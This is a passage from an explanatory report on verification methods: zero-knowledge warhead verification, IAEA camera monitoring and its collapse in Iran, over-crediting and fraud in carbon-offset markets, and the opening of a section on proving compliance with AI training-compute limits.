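In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) tried to combine the advantages of both methods. They propose using very slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies, and a mask shaped to complement the object. Suppose the object is a hollow ball with an outer radius of 10 cm and an inner radius of 8 cm. A neutron through the centre crosses 4 cm of metal, while one that just misses the hollow crosses 12 cm. If the mask is 12 cm thick at the first point and 4 cm at the second,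 both neutrons cross 16 cm in total. If the rest of the mask is shaped in the same way, the image should look like that of a flat plate.

Their results come entirely from simulations, in which 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapon-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with high confidence, and the image of an honest object was statistically the same as that of a plate. The host would first have to take the warhead apart out of the inspectors' sight and put its plutonium core in an opaque box. The inspectors would then check the boxes holding the other parts for radioactivity, to make sure none contained the core. Engel and Danagoulian later ran an experiment, reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), which they present as proof that such a measurement is feasible.

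### What a failed test reveals

A panel led by Sandia National Laboratories examined the bubble-detector proposal in September 2014. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) warns that the method hides the design only while everything works. If the beam stops halfway through, a detector that started at 3,000 and should have reached 5,000 has gained only 1,000 and reads 4,000. The detector behind the denser part, which started at 3,800, has gained 600 and reads 4,400. Each detector's shortfall from 5,000 is half the secret count that the full beam would have added, so the inspector has a picture of the warhead.

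A poorly aligned object would also reveal its edges. Information from errors too small to fail a single test could add up over many inspections if the inspector kept the results. A fake would also expose part of the preload, which may discourage the host from cheating. But the panel thought any system would have to show that it can reject a fake, and the demonstration could leak the same information.

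The panel suggests mixing all the detectors in a box before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector cannot tell which part of the image each one came from. A separate detector could check that the beam had delivered the right dose. Letting the host see the results first would also help, but the inspector would lose confidence if the host could withhold results it disliked.

Glaser and Goldston suggest a physical commitment to address this. The two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host then examines the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing secret, lets the inspector read them and compare them with the photographs. The host cannot alter the detectors unnoticed. It can still refuse to release them, but that would make the inspector suspicious.

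Even if a detector has no electronics, the host might tamper with the detector material itself. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) demonstrates a sensor material whose physical properties are intended to make its data trustworthy without trusted electronics or conventional cryptography. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* instead uses a neural network to judge encrypted measurements without decrypting them. This would protect the data during the analysis, but both sides would still need to trust the equipment that recorded and encrypted it.

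### Where the reference warhead comes from

All these comparisons show only that objects match. Marleau and colleagues point out that identical objects could all be empty containers. An empty container blocks almost nothing, so a detector with no preload records about 5,000 bubbles behind it. The host could present ten empty containers and ten detector sets with no preload, and every combination the inspector chose would pass. A Geiger counter might expose empty containers, but not ten identical dummies containing some radioactive material.

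The inspector therefore needs one warhead that she has other reasons to believe is real. Hecla and Danagoulian suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and take a warhead from a missile they choose at random. A country relies on its deployed missiles to deter attack, so arming them with dummies would be dangerous.

The host might still have put dummies on a few missiles in the hope that inspectors would choose one. Marleau and colleagues recommend taking several warheads and comparing them with each other, as do Hecla and Danagoulian. A mixture of real warheads and dummies would fail the comparison. Suppose a base has 100 missiles and the host has put identical dummies on half of them. If inspectors choose five at random, there is only about a 3% chance that all five are dummies. To raise that chance to even 49%, the host would need dummies on 87 of the missiles, which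 would mean giving up most of the force it was trying to protect.

This is probably the best available answer for warheads on missiles, but it doesn't work as well for other warheads. A future treaty might cover short-range weapons that the host keeps in storage, or older types that it no longer deploys. Keeping a dummy in storage does not weaken the host's defences, so finding a warhead there is poor evidence that it is real. Each type would also need its own reference warhead.

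Once the inspectors have a real warhead, they have to make sure no one replaces it. The bubble-detector method needs the same warhead at every later inspection, possibly for years, so both countries would have to guard it together, using tags and seals like those described earlier. The host can at least work out its preloads from other warheads of the same type, so it never needs to be alone with the reference warhead.

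The gamma-ray method could make this easier. Vavrek and colleagues envisage measuring the reference warhead and using the result as the standard for later warheads, provided nobody changes the foil between measurements. The two countries could then guard the foil instead of a nuclear weapon, though they would also have to keep the beam and detectors consistent. The paper leaves open how to establish that the reference warhead is real, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Princeton University (2016) also lists obtaining and confirming the reference warhead among the unresolved questions for the bubble-detector method.

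Sandia later described its own method, which cancels an image of an object with a matching anti-image so that the detector shows a constant rate. According to R&D World, the two countries would still have to agree on an authentic "golden" warhead before they could confirm that any other object was a warhead.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for checking the records that follow a country's warheads through storage and dismantlement. The prototype uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to avoid revealing sensitive details of the country's operations, and it combines hash functions so that neither country has to rely solely on one the other prefers. As with a supply-chain ledger, the first entry could be false, so inspectors would still need a physical comparison with a real warhead. They would also need another way to find warheads the host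 never declared.

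## Keeping watch between inspections: IAEA monitoring and Iran

Guarding a reference warhead for years would be a new task for inspectors, but the IAEA has long monitored civilian nuclear material while its staff are away. It tries to maintain "continuity of knowledge", so that an inspector can still rely in June on what she measured in January. In Iran the agency lost that continuity in stages. Iran first withheld recordings from the agency's cameras, then told the agency to remove many of the cameras, and later shut inspectors out of its most important sites.

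### How accounts, seals, cameras and visits fit together

Nuclear safeguards start with the operator's own accounts of how much nuclear material a plant holds, receives and ships, which inspectors test by weighing and sampling. As with the mass balance for certified mangoes, receipts minus shipments should equal the change in stock. In a large plant the two rarely match exactly, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, its accounts could be off by 25 kg, about three times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

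Seals and cameras help make up for this weakness. According to an equipment handbook the IAEA published around 2011, they should reveal any material that leaves by an unmeasured route. They also save inspectors from repeating measurements. An inspector might test 50 containers in a store, seal them and leave two cameras pointing at them. If the seals and pictures are in order on her next visit, she can rely on most of her earlier results.

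The cameras must take pictures often enough to catch a container on its way out. The agency wants at least two pictures of any movement, to show its direction. If removing a container takes at least ten minutes, a picture every four minutes is enough. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera.

According to an IAEA article, the agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. Inspectors still have to visit because cameras can show containers but not their contents.

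### Inside a safeguards camera

Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes the system that the agency began installing at about that time. A picture goes through five steps:

1. The camera takes the picture. It can take one every second.
2. Electronics inside the camera sign the picture and then encrypt it, so that outsiders cannot view it.
3. The camera saves the picture on its own memory card, and storage units in a tamper-indicating cabinet keep further copies.
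4. If the country allows it, the system sends the picture to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Otherwise, an inspector collects or reviews it on her next visit.
5. Software decrypts the picture, checks the signature and marks any change in the scene. An inspector compares what she sees with what the operator declared.

Opening the camera's housing destroys its keys, so a plant's owner cannot easily open the camera and feed it other pictures to sign.

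Backup batteries keep the camera and the storage units running through a power cut. The agency also has battery-powered lamps, because pictures of a dark room are useless as evidence. Cameras with a remote link send their status to Vienna every night, so technicians can notice a fault within a day. If a camera has no link, the agency may not learn of a fault until the next visit, which could be three months away.

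### What the signature stops

If an operator edits a picture, it will fail the signature check. Replacing today's pictures with last week's will produce the wrong times, and deleting pictures will leave a gap in the sequence.

A signing camera would still produce a valid signature if someone placed a photograph in front of its lens, as Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues note in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*. Cameras that watch each other can make this harder. The team also proposes shining spots of light into the room in an unpredictable pattern and checking that they appear in the pictures. If the light takes one of four colours at random for each of ten pictures, an old recording has about a one in a million chance of matching them all. In a test, a blue spot on a toolbox was clearly visible in a bright room, but the team had not yet automated the search for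 spots. This method would not expose a dummy container, because the light would fall on it just as it does on a real one.

The camera's design cannot make a country hand over the pictures or leave the camera in place, and the camera cannot record what happens in a workshop in another town.

### Recording without access

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let the IAEA monitor more than Iran's basic safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to cut back its commitments in May 2019.

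In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to reduce inspections unless the United States lifted its sanctions, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. On 21 February 2021, Iran and the agency agreed on a temporary arrangement of up to three months (IAEA, 2021), which they later extended. Iran stopped the extra measures on 23 February.

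Under this arrangement the cameras kept recording and inspectors serviced them about every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The agency would get them only if Iran returned to the deal. The sealed recordings worked rather like a cryptographic commitment, because they fixed the evidence without revealing it. A commitment doesn't oblige the holder to reveal the data later, and the holder can still lose or destroy it.

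In June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and Iran then removed the others, Israel National News reports. The footage from the destroyed camera was missing. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, as saying "we have doubts" about Iran's explanation.

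Iranian officials had also claimed that hackers could use the cameras for spying. In response, Grossi showed journalists a camera and pointed out that it was not connected to any general network. The agency offered Iran's security officials a sample to examine. It installed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021 but could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

### The removal of 27 cameras

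On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran asked the agency to remove the equipment it had installed under the 2015 deal. Iran said this equipment went beyond its obligations under the basic safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association describes the request as retaliation for the resolution.

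Between 9 and 11 June the agency removed 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant, and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. About 40 other cameras stayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Grossi warned that if the cameras returned within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings, but after a longer break it would need much stricter measures. The agency did not dispute Iran's right to end these voluntary measures.

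The cameras were not reinstalled. IAEA (2025) states that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows (the spinning tubes and the flexible joints in them), heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment). It adds that this knowledge "will not be possible to restore".

The agency could still measure much of the enriched uranium, because inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants. They could also count the centrifuges installed there, but not any that Iran kept elsewhere.

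### Ten centrifuges a day for 500 days

A camera installed later cannot reduce the uncertainty left by such a gap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a workshop can make 10 centrifuges a day and nobody watches it for 500 days. It may have made any number from zero to 5,000. A new camera then records 1,000 more over the next 100 days. The total since the gap began is now between 1,000 and 6,000, and the uncertainty will stay at 5,000 however long the camera runs.

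Other evidence can reduce the number of machines that could be missing. If inspectors find 3,000 machines made during the gap, at most 2,000 more can exist elsewhere. If delivery records show that the workshop received only enough carbon fibre for 3,500, that number falls to 500. But those records come from the workshop's owner, who may have bought fibre from another supplier. The IAEA had this problem in Iran, where it could not tell how many rotors the country was making from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored.

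The IAEA's September 2022 report, which has the same title as Grossi's June warning, lists what the agency would need if Iran returned to the deal. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the unmonitored period. The agency would have to test them for consistency and check that the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. Even if the records and recordings passed these checks, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with the situation before February 2021. The recordings may no longer exist, because they were stored at the monitored sites and Israel and the United States have since bombed some of those sites.

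### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which describes what followed. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

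Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. They have not returned to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and caused more damage to nuclear facilities. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

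As of the November 2026 report, inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or the location of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. Grossi has said that the 60% material could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

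The agency also knows very little about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that about 17 months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

### Iran's reasons and the agency's reply

Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the US president publicly threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran has also argued that it has no legal duty to accept full monitoring under such a threat. It accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and faults Grossi and the agency's board for their response to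 the attacks. In November 2026 it objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy.

The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In its June report, the agency called verification of the uranium "long overdue" (The Korea Times, 2026). But it also accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. He promised Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information and suggested a gradual return.

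Iran's security concern has some substance, since reporting where the uranium is could help someone bomb it. The concern does not remove Iran's legal duty, but it affects what kind of monitoring Iran might accept. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the weights in Iran's records add up to 440.9 kg without revealing any location. The proof would add little assurance, because no inspector has weighed the material since the strikes.

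### What a missing recording shows

When signed pictures stop arriving, the verifier learns that something has interrupted them. If the inspected country admits cutting them off, this is good evidence that it is not cooperating. The IAEA's board could refer Iran to the Security Council on that basis without proving that any uranium had gone into a weapon.

The interruption is stronger evidence of hidden activity if an honest party would be unlikely to do the same. In the factory example, with invented probabilities, the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the factory is cheating, and that a cheating factory would cut off its camera 90% of the time. If an honest factory would do so only 10% of the time, a cut-off camera raises the chance of cheating to about 69%. If honest factories also have a strong reason to refuse, and would do so 60% of the time, the chance rises only to about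 27%.

Iran has reasons to refuse whether or not it is hiding something, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in peacetime. The agency says only that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material, and does not claim that Iran has diverted any.

### What inspectors could rebuild

A new baseline inspection would be most useful for the uranium, because inspectors have an earlier figure to compare the results with. They could weigh the material, measure its enrichment, and place it under new seals and cameras. If they found all 440.9 kg, they would know the stock still existed, even without knowing where it had been in the meantime.

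Finding only 400 kg would be harder to interpret. The other 40.9 kg could lie under a collapsed building, or Iran could have moved it to a secret site. By Grossi's estimate, that amount is roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Dust samples could show that highly enriched uranium had been handled in a building, but not how much. To settle the question, inspectors might have to wait for Iran to clear the rubble, and they would need to watch the work.

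Even if inspectors counted all of the known stock, Iran could have enriched more uranium at an undeclared plant, using centrifuges and ore concentrate that the agency had already lost track of. The inspectors would therefore also have to search for such a plant, without knowing how many centrifuges to look for.

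## Emissions and carbon credits: measurements and baselines

Carbon credits depend partly on what would have happened without the project that earned them. No inspector could ever measure that, even with full access, whereas she could weigh Iran's uranium if she could find and reach it.

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. If its permit allowed this, the factory that emits 10,950 tonnes against a limit of 10,000 could report its emissions honestly and buy 950 credits to cover the excess. The project's developer calculates the saving with a method that a certifier, such as Verra or Gold Standard, has approved. An outside auditor checks the calculation, and the certifier then issues the credits. The basic sum is:

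saving = emissions without the project − emissions with the project

The second term is a measured input. Instruments can record how much fuel a stove burns or how many trees are standing, and they could sign the result. The first term, the baseline, is a counterfactual input, so no sensor can record it and there is no true reading to sign.

### A forest with two baselines

Suppose a project protects a forest. Before it starts, the developer predicts that the forest would otherwise lose 1,000 hectares over ten years. The forest loses 300, so the developer claims credit for 700. A researcher then studies similar land without a project and estimates that the forest would otherwise have lost only 400.

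| | Developer's prediction | Matched land |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the project | 1,000 hectares | 400 hectares |
| Loss with the project | 300 hectares | 300 hectares |
| Saving | 700 hectares | 100 hectares |
| Credits at 400 tonnes a hectare | 280,000 | 40,000 |

A satellite that signs its images could confirm the observed loss of 300 hectares, but the images contain no information about the developer's baseline of 1,000. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the developer subtracted and multiplied correctly, but nobody doubts the arithmetic. Better measurement would also change the result very little. A 10% error in the observed loss changes the result by 12,000 credits, while a 10% error in the baseline changes it by 40,000, which equals the entire true saving.

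Besides wasting the buyers' money, these credits can increase emissions. If buyers emit 280,000 tonnes they would otherwise have cut, and the project saves 40,000, total emissions rise by 240,000 tonnes.

### Comparing forest projects with similar land

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 forest projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the project's forest out of other land:

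1. The researchers look for areas without a project that have similar features and face similar pressure from deforestation.
2. They give each area a weight, so that the weighted total matches the deforestation in the project's forest before the project began.
3. They apply the same weights to what those areas lost afterwards.

If one area has a weight of 0.6 and lost 500 hectares, and another has a weight of 0.4 and lost 250, the estimate is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 250 = 400 hectares.

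Some projects covered several sites, and West and colleagues dropped five sites where the match was poor. Of the remaining 26, only six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for a comparison of credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimate that 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, matched real emissions savings. The projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021, so the real share would be nearer 9%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million to offset their own emissions.

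The results were best in Peru. Projects there saved an average of 686 or 1,269 hectares a year, depending on the set of control areas, but their baselines had predicted losses of 3,661 hectares a year. West and colleagues suggest three explanations for such baselines: developers may have extended an alarming past trend that no longer applied, the rules usually fixed the baseline for ten years, and some developers may have inflated the baseline to sell more credits.

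*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), a formal rebuttal, disputes the forest-cover data and the choice of control areas. Verra has also objected that such comparisons miss local threats. This objection is serious for any single project, because a forest beside a planned road may be in much more danger than land that resembled it over the previous decade. If developers tend to choose threatened forests, the comparisons would also err in the same direction across many projects.

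West and colleagues had partly tested for this by comparing operating projects with sites that developers had also chosen but that became projects later. They again found no significant reduction. An earlier study that they discuss found deforestation of 0.2% a year in projects and 0.4% on matched land, which would mean that projects halved the loss. Even that saving was well below what the developers had claimed. The evidence that baselines were much too high is therefore stronger than the evidence that most projects achieved nothing.

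### Surveys about cookstoves

Cookstove projects give families stoves that burn less wood or charcoal, or use a cleaner fuel. Even their measured inputs are often poor. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) studied 51 projects in 25 countries. Together, these projects had received 40% of all credits issued under the methods the paper examined. It recalculated each project's savings from published research and estimated that the sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as those savings justified.

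Many projects rely on short surveys. One method's standard survey asks whether a household used the new stove in the last week or month. A "yes" counts as full use for the next one or two years, with a discount if the family also reports using its old stove. The developer hires the interviewers, and families may give the answers they think the interviewers want.

| | Projects' own surveys | Independent research |
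|---|---|---|
| New stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on a new stove in households that use one | 98% | 52% |
| Meals for which families also use the old stove | 2% | 68% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that new stoves cooked 84% of meals according to the projects, but about 30% according to independent research. That difference alone would inflate the savings nearly threefold. The most important error was in the share of firewood that comes from trees that do not grow back. Burning wood adds much less carbon dioxide to the air over time if new trees replace it, so a higher figure for this share earns projects more credits for the same amount of wood saved.

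The independent figures come from similar projects elsewhere, so they are better evidence about the sample as a whole than about any one developer.

Gold Standard also has a method that uses meters or fuel sales to track every household. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate that it gives only 1.5 times as many credits as it should. This is the best evidence in the carbon market that authenticated measurements would help, although the metered projects in the sample used pellet stoves, which may explain part of the difference. The method still has to infer the fuel saved from the fuel used. It assumes that the family would have got the same energy from its old stove, so if cheaper fuel leads a family to cook an extra meal, that meal counts as a saving.

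Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024), replying as practitioners in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting*, agree that many projects receive too many credits but object to reforms that would leave out the poorest households. A family that gathers its own wood has no gas meter or pellet receipts. Temperature sensors on a random sample of stoves could measure use in such homes, if someone independent of the developer chose the sample.

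### Correct readings from projects that save nothing

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued. The review included only experiments and observational studies with a credible comparison, and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

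| Project | Share of credits that were real | What an instrument could record | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction | Electricity generated | Nobody would have built the wind farm without credits |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction | Trees standing | How many trees the owner would have cut |
| Cookstoves | 11% | Fuel burned in the new stove | Fuel the old stove would have burned |
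| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Gas destroyed | Gas the plant would have released |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forest lost | Forest that would have gone without the project |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Gas destroyed | Gas the plant would have released |

Wind power shows most clearly that an accurate measurement doesn't establish the baseline. Electricity meters are among the most reliable instruments, and a wind farm's output is easy to sign. But if the owner would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits have not reduced emissions.

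The two gas projects also use similar instruments but have very different results. A plant paid for each tonne of waste gas it destroys has a reason to make more of it, and a meter would correctly record the extra tonnes.

The review only partly confirms the earlier studies, because it builds on some of the same research. West, Gill-Wiehl and Haya helped write it, and its 11% for cookstoves is almost exactly what an overcount of 9.2 times implies. Its sample of projects is also not random. If the average applied to the factory's 950 credits, they would represent at most about 152 tonnes of real savings.

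### The charges against C-Quest's managers

Surveys can also be false because someone altered them. In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme In The Market* (2024), federal prosecutors in New York accuse Kenneth Newcombe, former chief executive of the cookstove developer C-Quest, and Tridip Goswami, who ran its carbon accounting, of fraudulently obtaining credits worth tens of millions of dollars.

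According to the indictment, surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed only about half the expected savings. Goswami allegedly wrote that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results", and the managers had an outsider fill in false forms to match the new numbers.

Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt only the stoves in the survey sample before counting them. Suppose a company has installed 10,000 stoves and 40% are broken. A sample of 100 should contain about 40 broken ones. By repairing those 40, the company can claim credits for all 10,000 stoves instead of 6,000. A signed photograph of each sampled stove would be genuine, much as Volkswagen's cars really were clean during the test. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the sample herself and visiting before the company learns which stoves are in it.

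C-Quest reported the misconduct itself, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. It agreed to cancel or void as many credits as it had improperly received. Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025) adds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with the company without a fine. Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and is cooperating.

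Newcombe denies wrongdoing and has called the accusations part of an investor's plot to take over the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024) reports that a judge delayed the trial in December 2024 because of his cancer treatment. In August 2025 the judge declined the government's request to speed up the case, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). A year later, Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* still listed nothing after the indictment, so it appears no jury has yet heard the charges against the two men.

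Newcombe also sat on Verra's board from 2007 to December 2023, according to e-mc2.gr's *Ex-carbon offsetting boss charged in New York with multimillion-dollar fraud*, a repost of a Guardian article. A buyer might reasonably expect a certifier to be more independent of a seller of credits, though his board seat doesn't show that Verra knew of any false data.

### Forged coal tests in China

China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021, works with measured emissions and does not need a baseline for each project. Its data could still be false. A power station can calculate its emissions from its coal:

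carbon dioxide = coal burned × share of carbon in the coal × 44/12

The last factor converts the weight of carbon into the weight of carbon dioxide, assuming that all the carbon burns. A plant that burns a million tonnes of coal containing 60% carbon emits 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a laboratory reports 55% instead, the calculated emissions are about 183,000 tonnes too low, even though the coal was weighed accurately.

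In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four firms for faking emissions reports, according to Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022). S&P Global reports that the ministry found one of them, Zhongtan Nengtou, had forged coal tests and advised power companies to submit fake samples. A laboratory in Liaoning issued monthly test reports even though it had not received samples every month, according to China Daily. At a third firm, SinoCarbon, employees signed verification documents for work they had taken no part in, and the firm overlooked falsified tests and obvious errors. China Policy's *Cracking down on carbon cowboys* notes that SinoCarbon had helped the ministry design China's carbon markets.

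Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* says reports about Zhongtan had already appeared in July 2021. The ministry's findings followed a campaign of checks between October and December, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data*.

Cryptography could have prevented some of this. The ministry also found altered test dates. If a laboratory had to publish a commitment on the day each sample arrived, it could not have invented a sample months later. But the commitment would not show which coal was in the bag. To check that, an inspector would need to take some samples from the plant's conveyor belt herself and send them to a second laboratory.

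### What tokens and digital monitoring changed

Developers can replace surveys with data sent automatically from meters, phone apps and satellites. This makes forgery harder, because someone has to interfere with many instruments instead of one spreadsheet. As the metered cookstoves suggest, it can also make the measured inputs much better, but the baseline remains an estimate.

Tokenising credits changed the inputs even less. Toucan, a project launched in 2021, let owners turn Verra credits into blockchain tokens. Originally, an owner retired the credit in Verra's register, which normally means someone has used it to offset emissions, and Toucan issued a token in its place. KlimaDAO, an online organisation with its own digital currency, bought large numbers of these tokens to back that currency.

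The blockchain made ownership and trading visible to everyone, and it prevented an owner from selling the same token twice. Like ledgers for goods, it could not correct a false first entry. If the forest developer turned its 280,000 credits into tokens, anyone could follow each one from buyer to buyer, but 240,000 of them would still represent no emissions saving.

Toucan also pooled credits from different projects at a single price, which encouraged owners to deposit their worst ones. If a pool pays $5 for any credit, an owner with one worth $10 elsewhere and one worth $2 will deposit the $2 credit. Verra banned tokens based on retired credits in May 2022, because a retired credit is supposed to be out of circulation.

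### Better baselines, auditors and labels

The most useful reform is to have someone other than the seller set the baseline. West and colleagues recommend dynamic baselines, which track deforestation on control land during the project. This replaces the developer's prediction with measurements that a satellite could sign, but it still assumes that the control land shows what would have happened in the project's forest. West and colleagues warn that good matches may be hard to find and that someone could deliberately damage the control land to make the project look better. A certifier could make such damage harder to target by choosing the control areas itself, publishing only a cryptographic commitment to the list, and revealing the list when the project claims its credits.

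A government agency could instead set one baseline for a whole region. Developers would have less opportunity to inflate it, and they could not claim credit for a fall in deforestation caused by new laws. But a government whose region earns money from credits also has a reason to predict heavy deforestation.

Auditors also need independence from the seller, who usually chooses and pays them. In a randomised trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the organisers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The plants then polluted less. Rechecking is probably essential, since an auditor with no stake in the result may still sign without looking, as SinoCarbon's employees did. Even an honest auditor can only confirm that a baseline follows the approved method, so this reform would do more against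 false surveys than against unrealistic predictions.

Certifiers can also issue fewer credits than the calculation suggests, to allow for error. A flat 20% discount would leave the forest developer with 224,000 credits for a saving of 40,000 tonnes. Basing the discount on the uncertainty works better. If the matched land implies a loss of between 350 and 450 hectares, the certifier could use 350 and issue 20,000 credits. A developer who paid for better evidence could then earn more. A partial discount would still leave too many credits for a wind farm that its owner would have built anyway, because those credits represent no saving.

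For such projects, the certifier has to decide whether the credits made a difference. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the review of 2,346 projects, suggests allowing credits only for projects that are hard to finance otherwise, according to TUM (2024). The Kenyan company KOKO may have run such a project. TechCabal's *Selling the absence of smoke* (2026) reports that KOKO sold stoves costing about $62 to make for about $16, relied on credits for the difference, and supplied 1.5 million households. It closed in January 2026 after failing to get a letter from Kenya agreeing not to count the same savings towards the country's own climate targets. The closure is fairly good evidence that the stoves depended on credits, though it doesn't show how much carbon each stove saved.

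New quality labels are meant to spare buyers from examining all this themselves. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body, assesses certifiers and their methods and lets credits that pass carry its label. It refused the label to existing renewable-energy methods in 2024 and approved Gold Standard's metered cookstove method in 2025. Both decisions fit the research. But the label covers the method, not each project's data, so a developer could follow an approved method and still submit false readings.

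Some experts oppose any use of credits as offsets. Doreen Stabinsky is on the technical council of the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets. TechCabal quotes her as saying that companies should not use credits of any kind to compensate for fossil emissions. A company could still pay to protect the forest, but it would also have to cut its own emissions. An inflated baseline would then waste some of the company's money without letting it emit more.

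## Checking rules on AI training and computing power

The computing used to train an AI model is a real quantity that chips could log as they work, unlike a carbon baseline, which describes emissions that never happened. Suppose a company has agreed not to train any model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. It has to convince a foreign government that it kept to the limit, without revealing its models or data.

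A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of data. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang noted in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that rules for the most advanced AI increasingly use total training computation to decide which models count as high-impact. But enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves.

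### The inputs to a proof about training

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the company's word. The public statement would contain the limit and commitments to the training program, the data and the finished weights. The witness would be the program, data and weights themselves. The relation would hold if:

- the starting weights came from an agreed random-number generator;
- running the committed program on the committed data produced the finished weights;
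- the run took no more than 5 × 10^25 operations.

The first condition stops the company from splitting one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. But the relation covers only one model, so the company could also train a larger model without disclosing it.

| Input | What a proof could show | What the verifier still needs to know |
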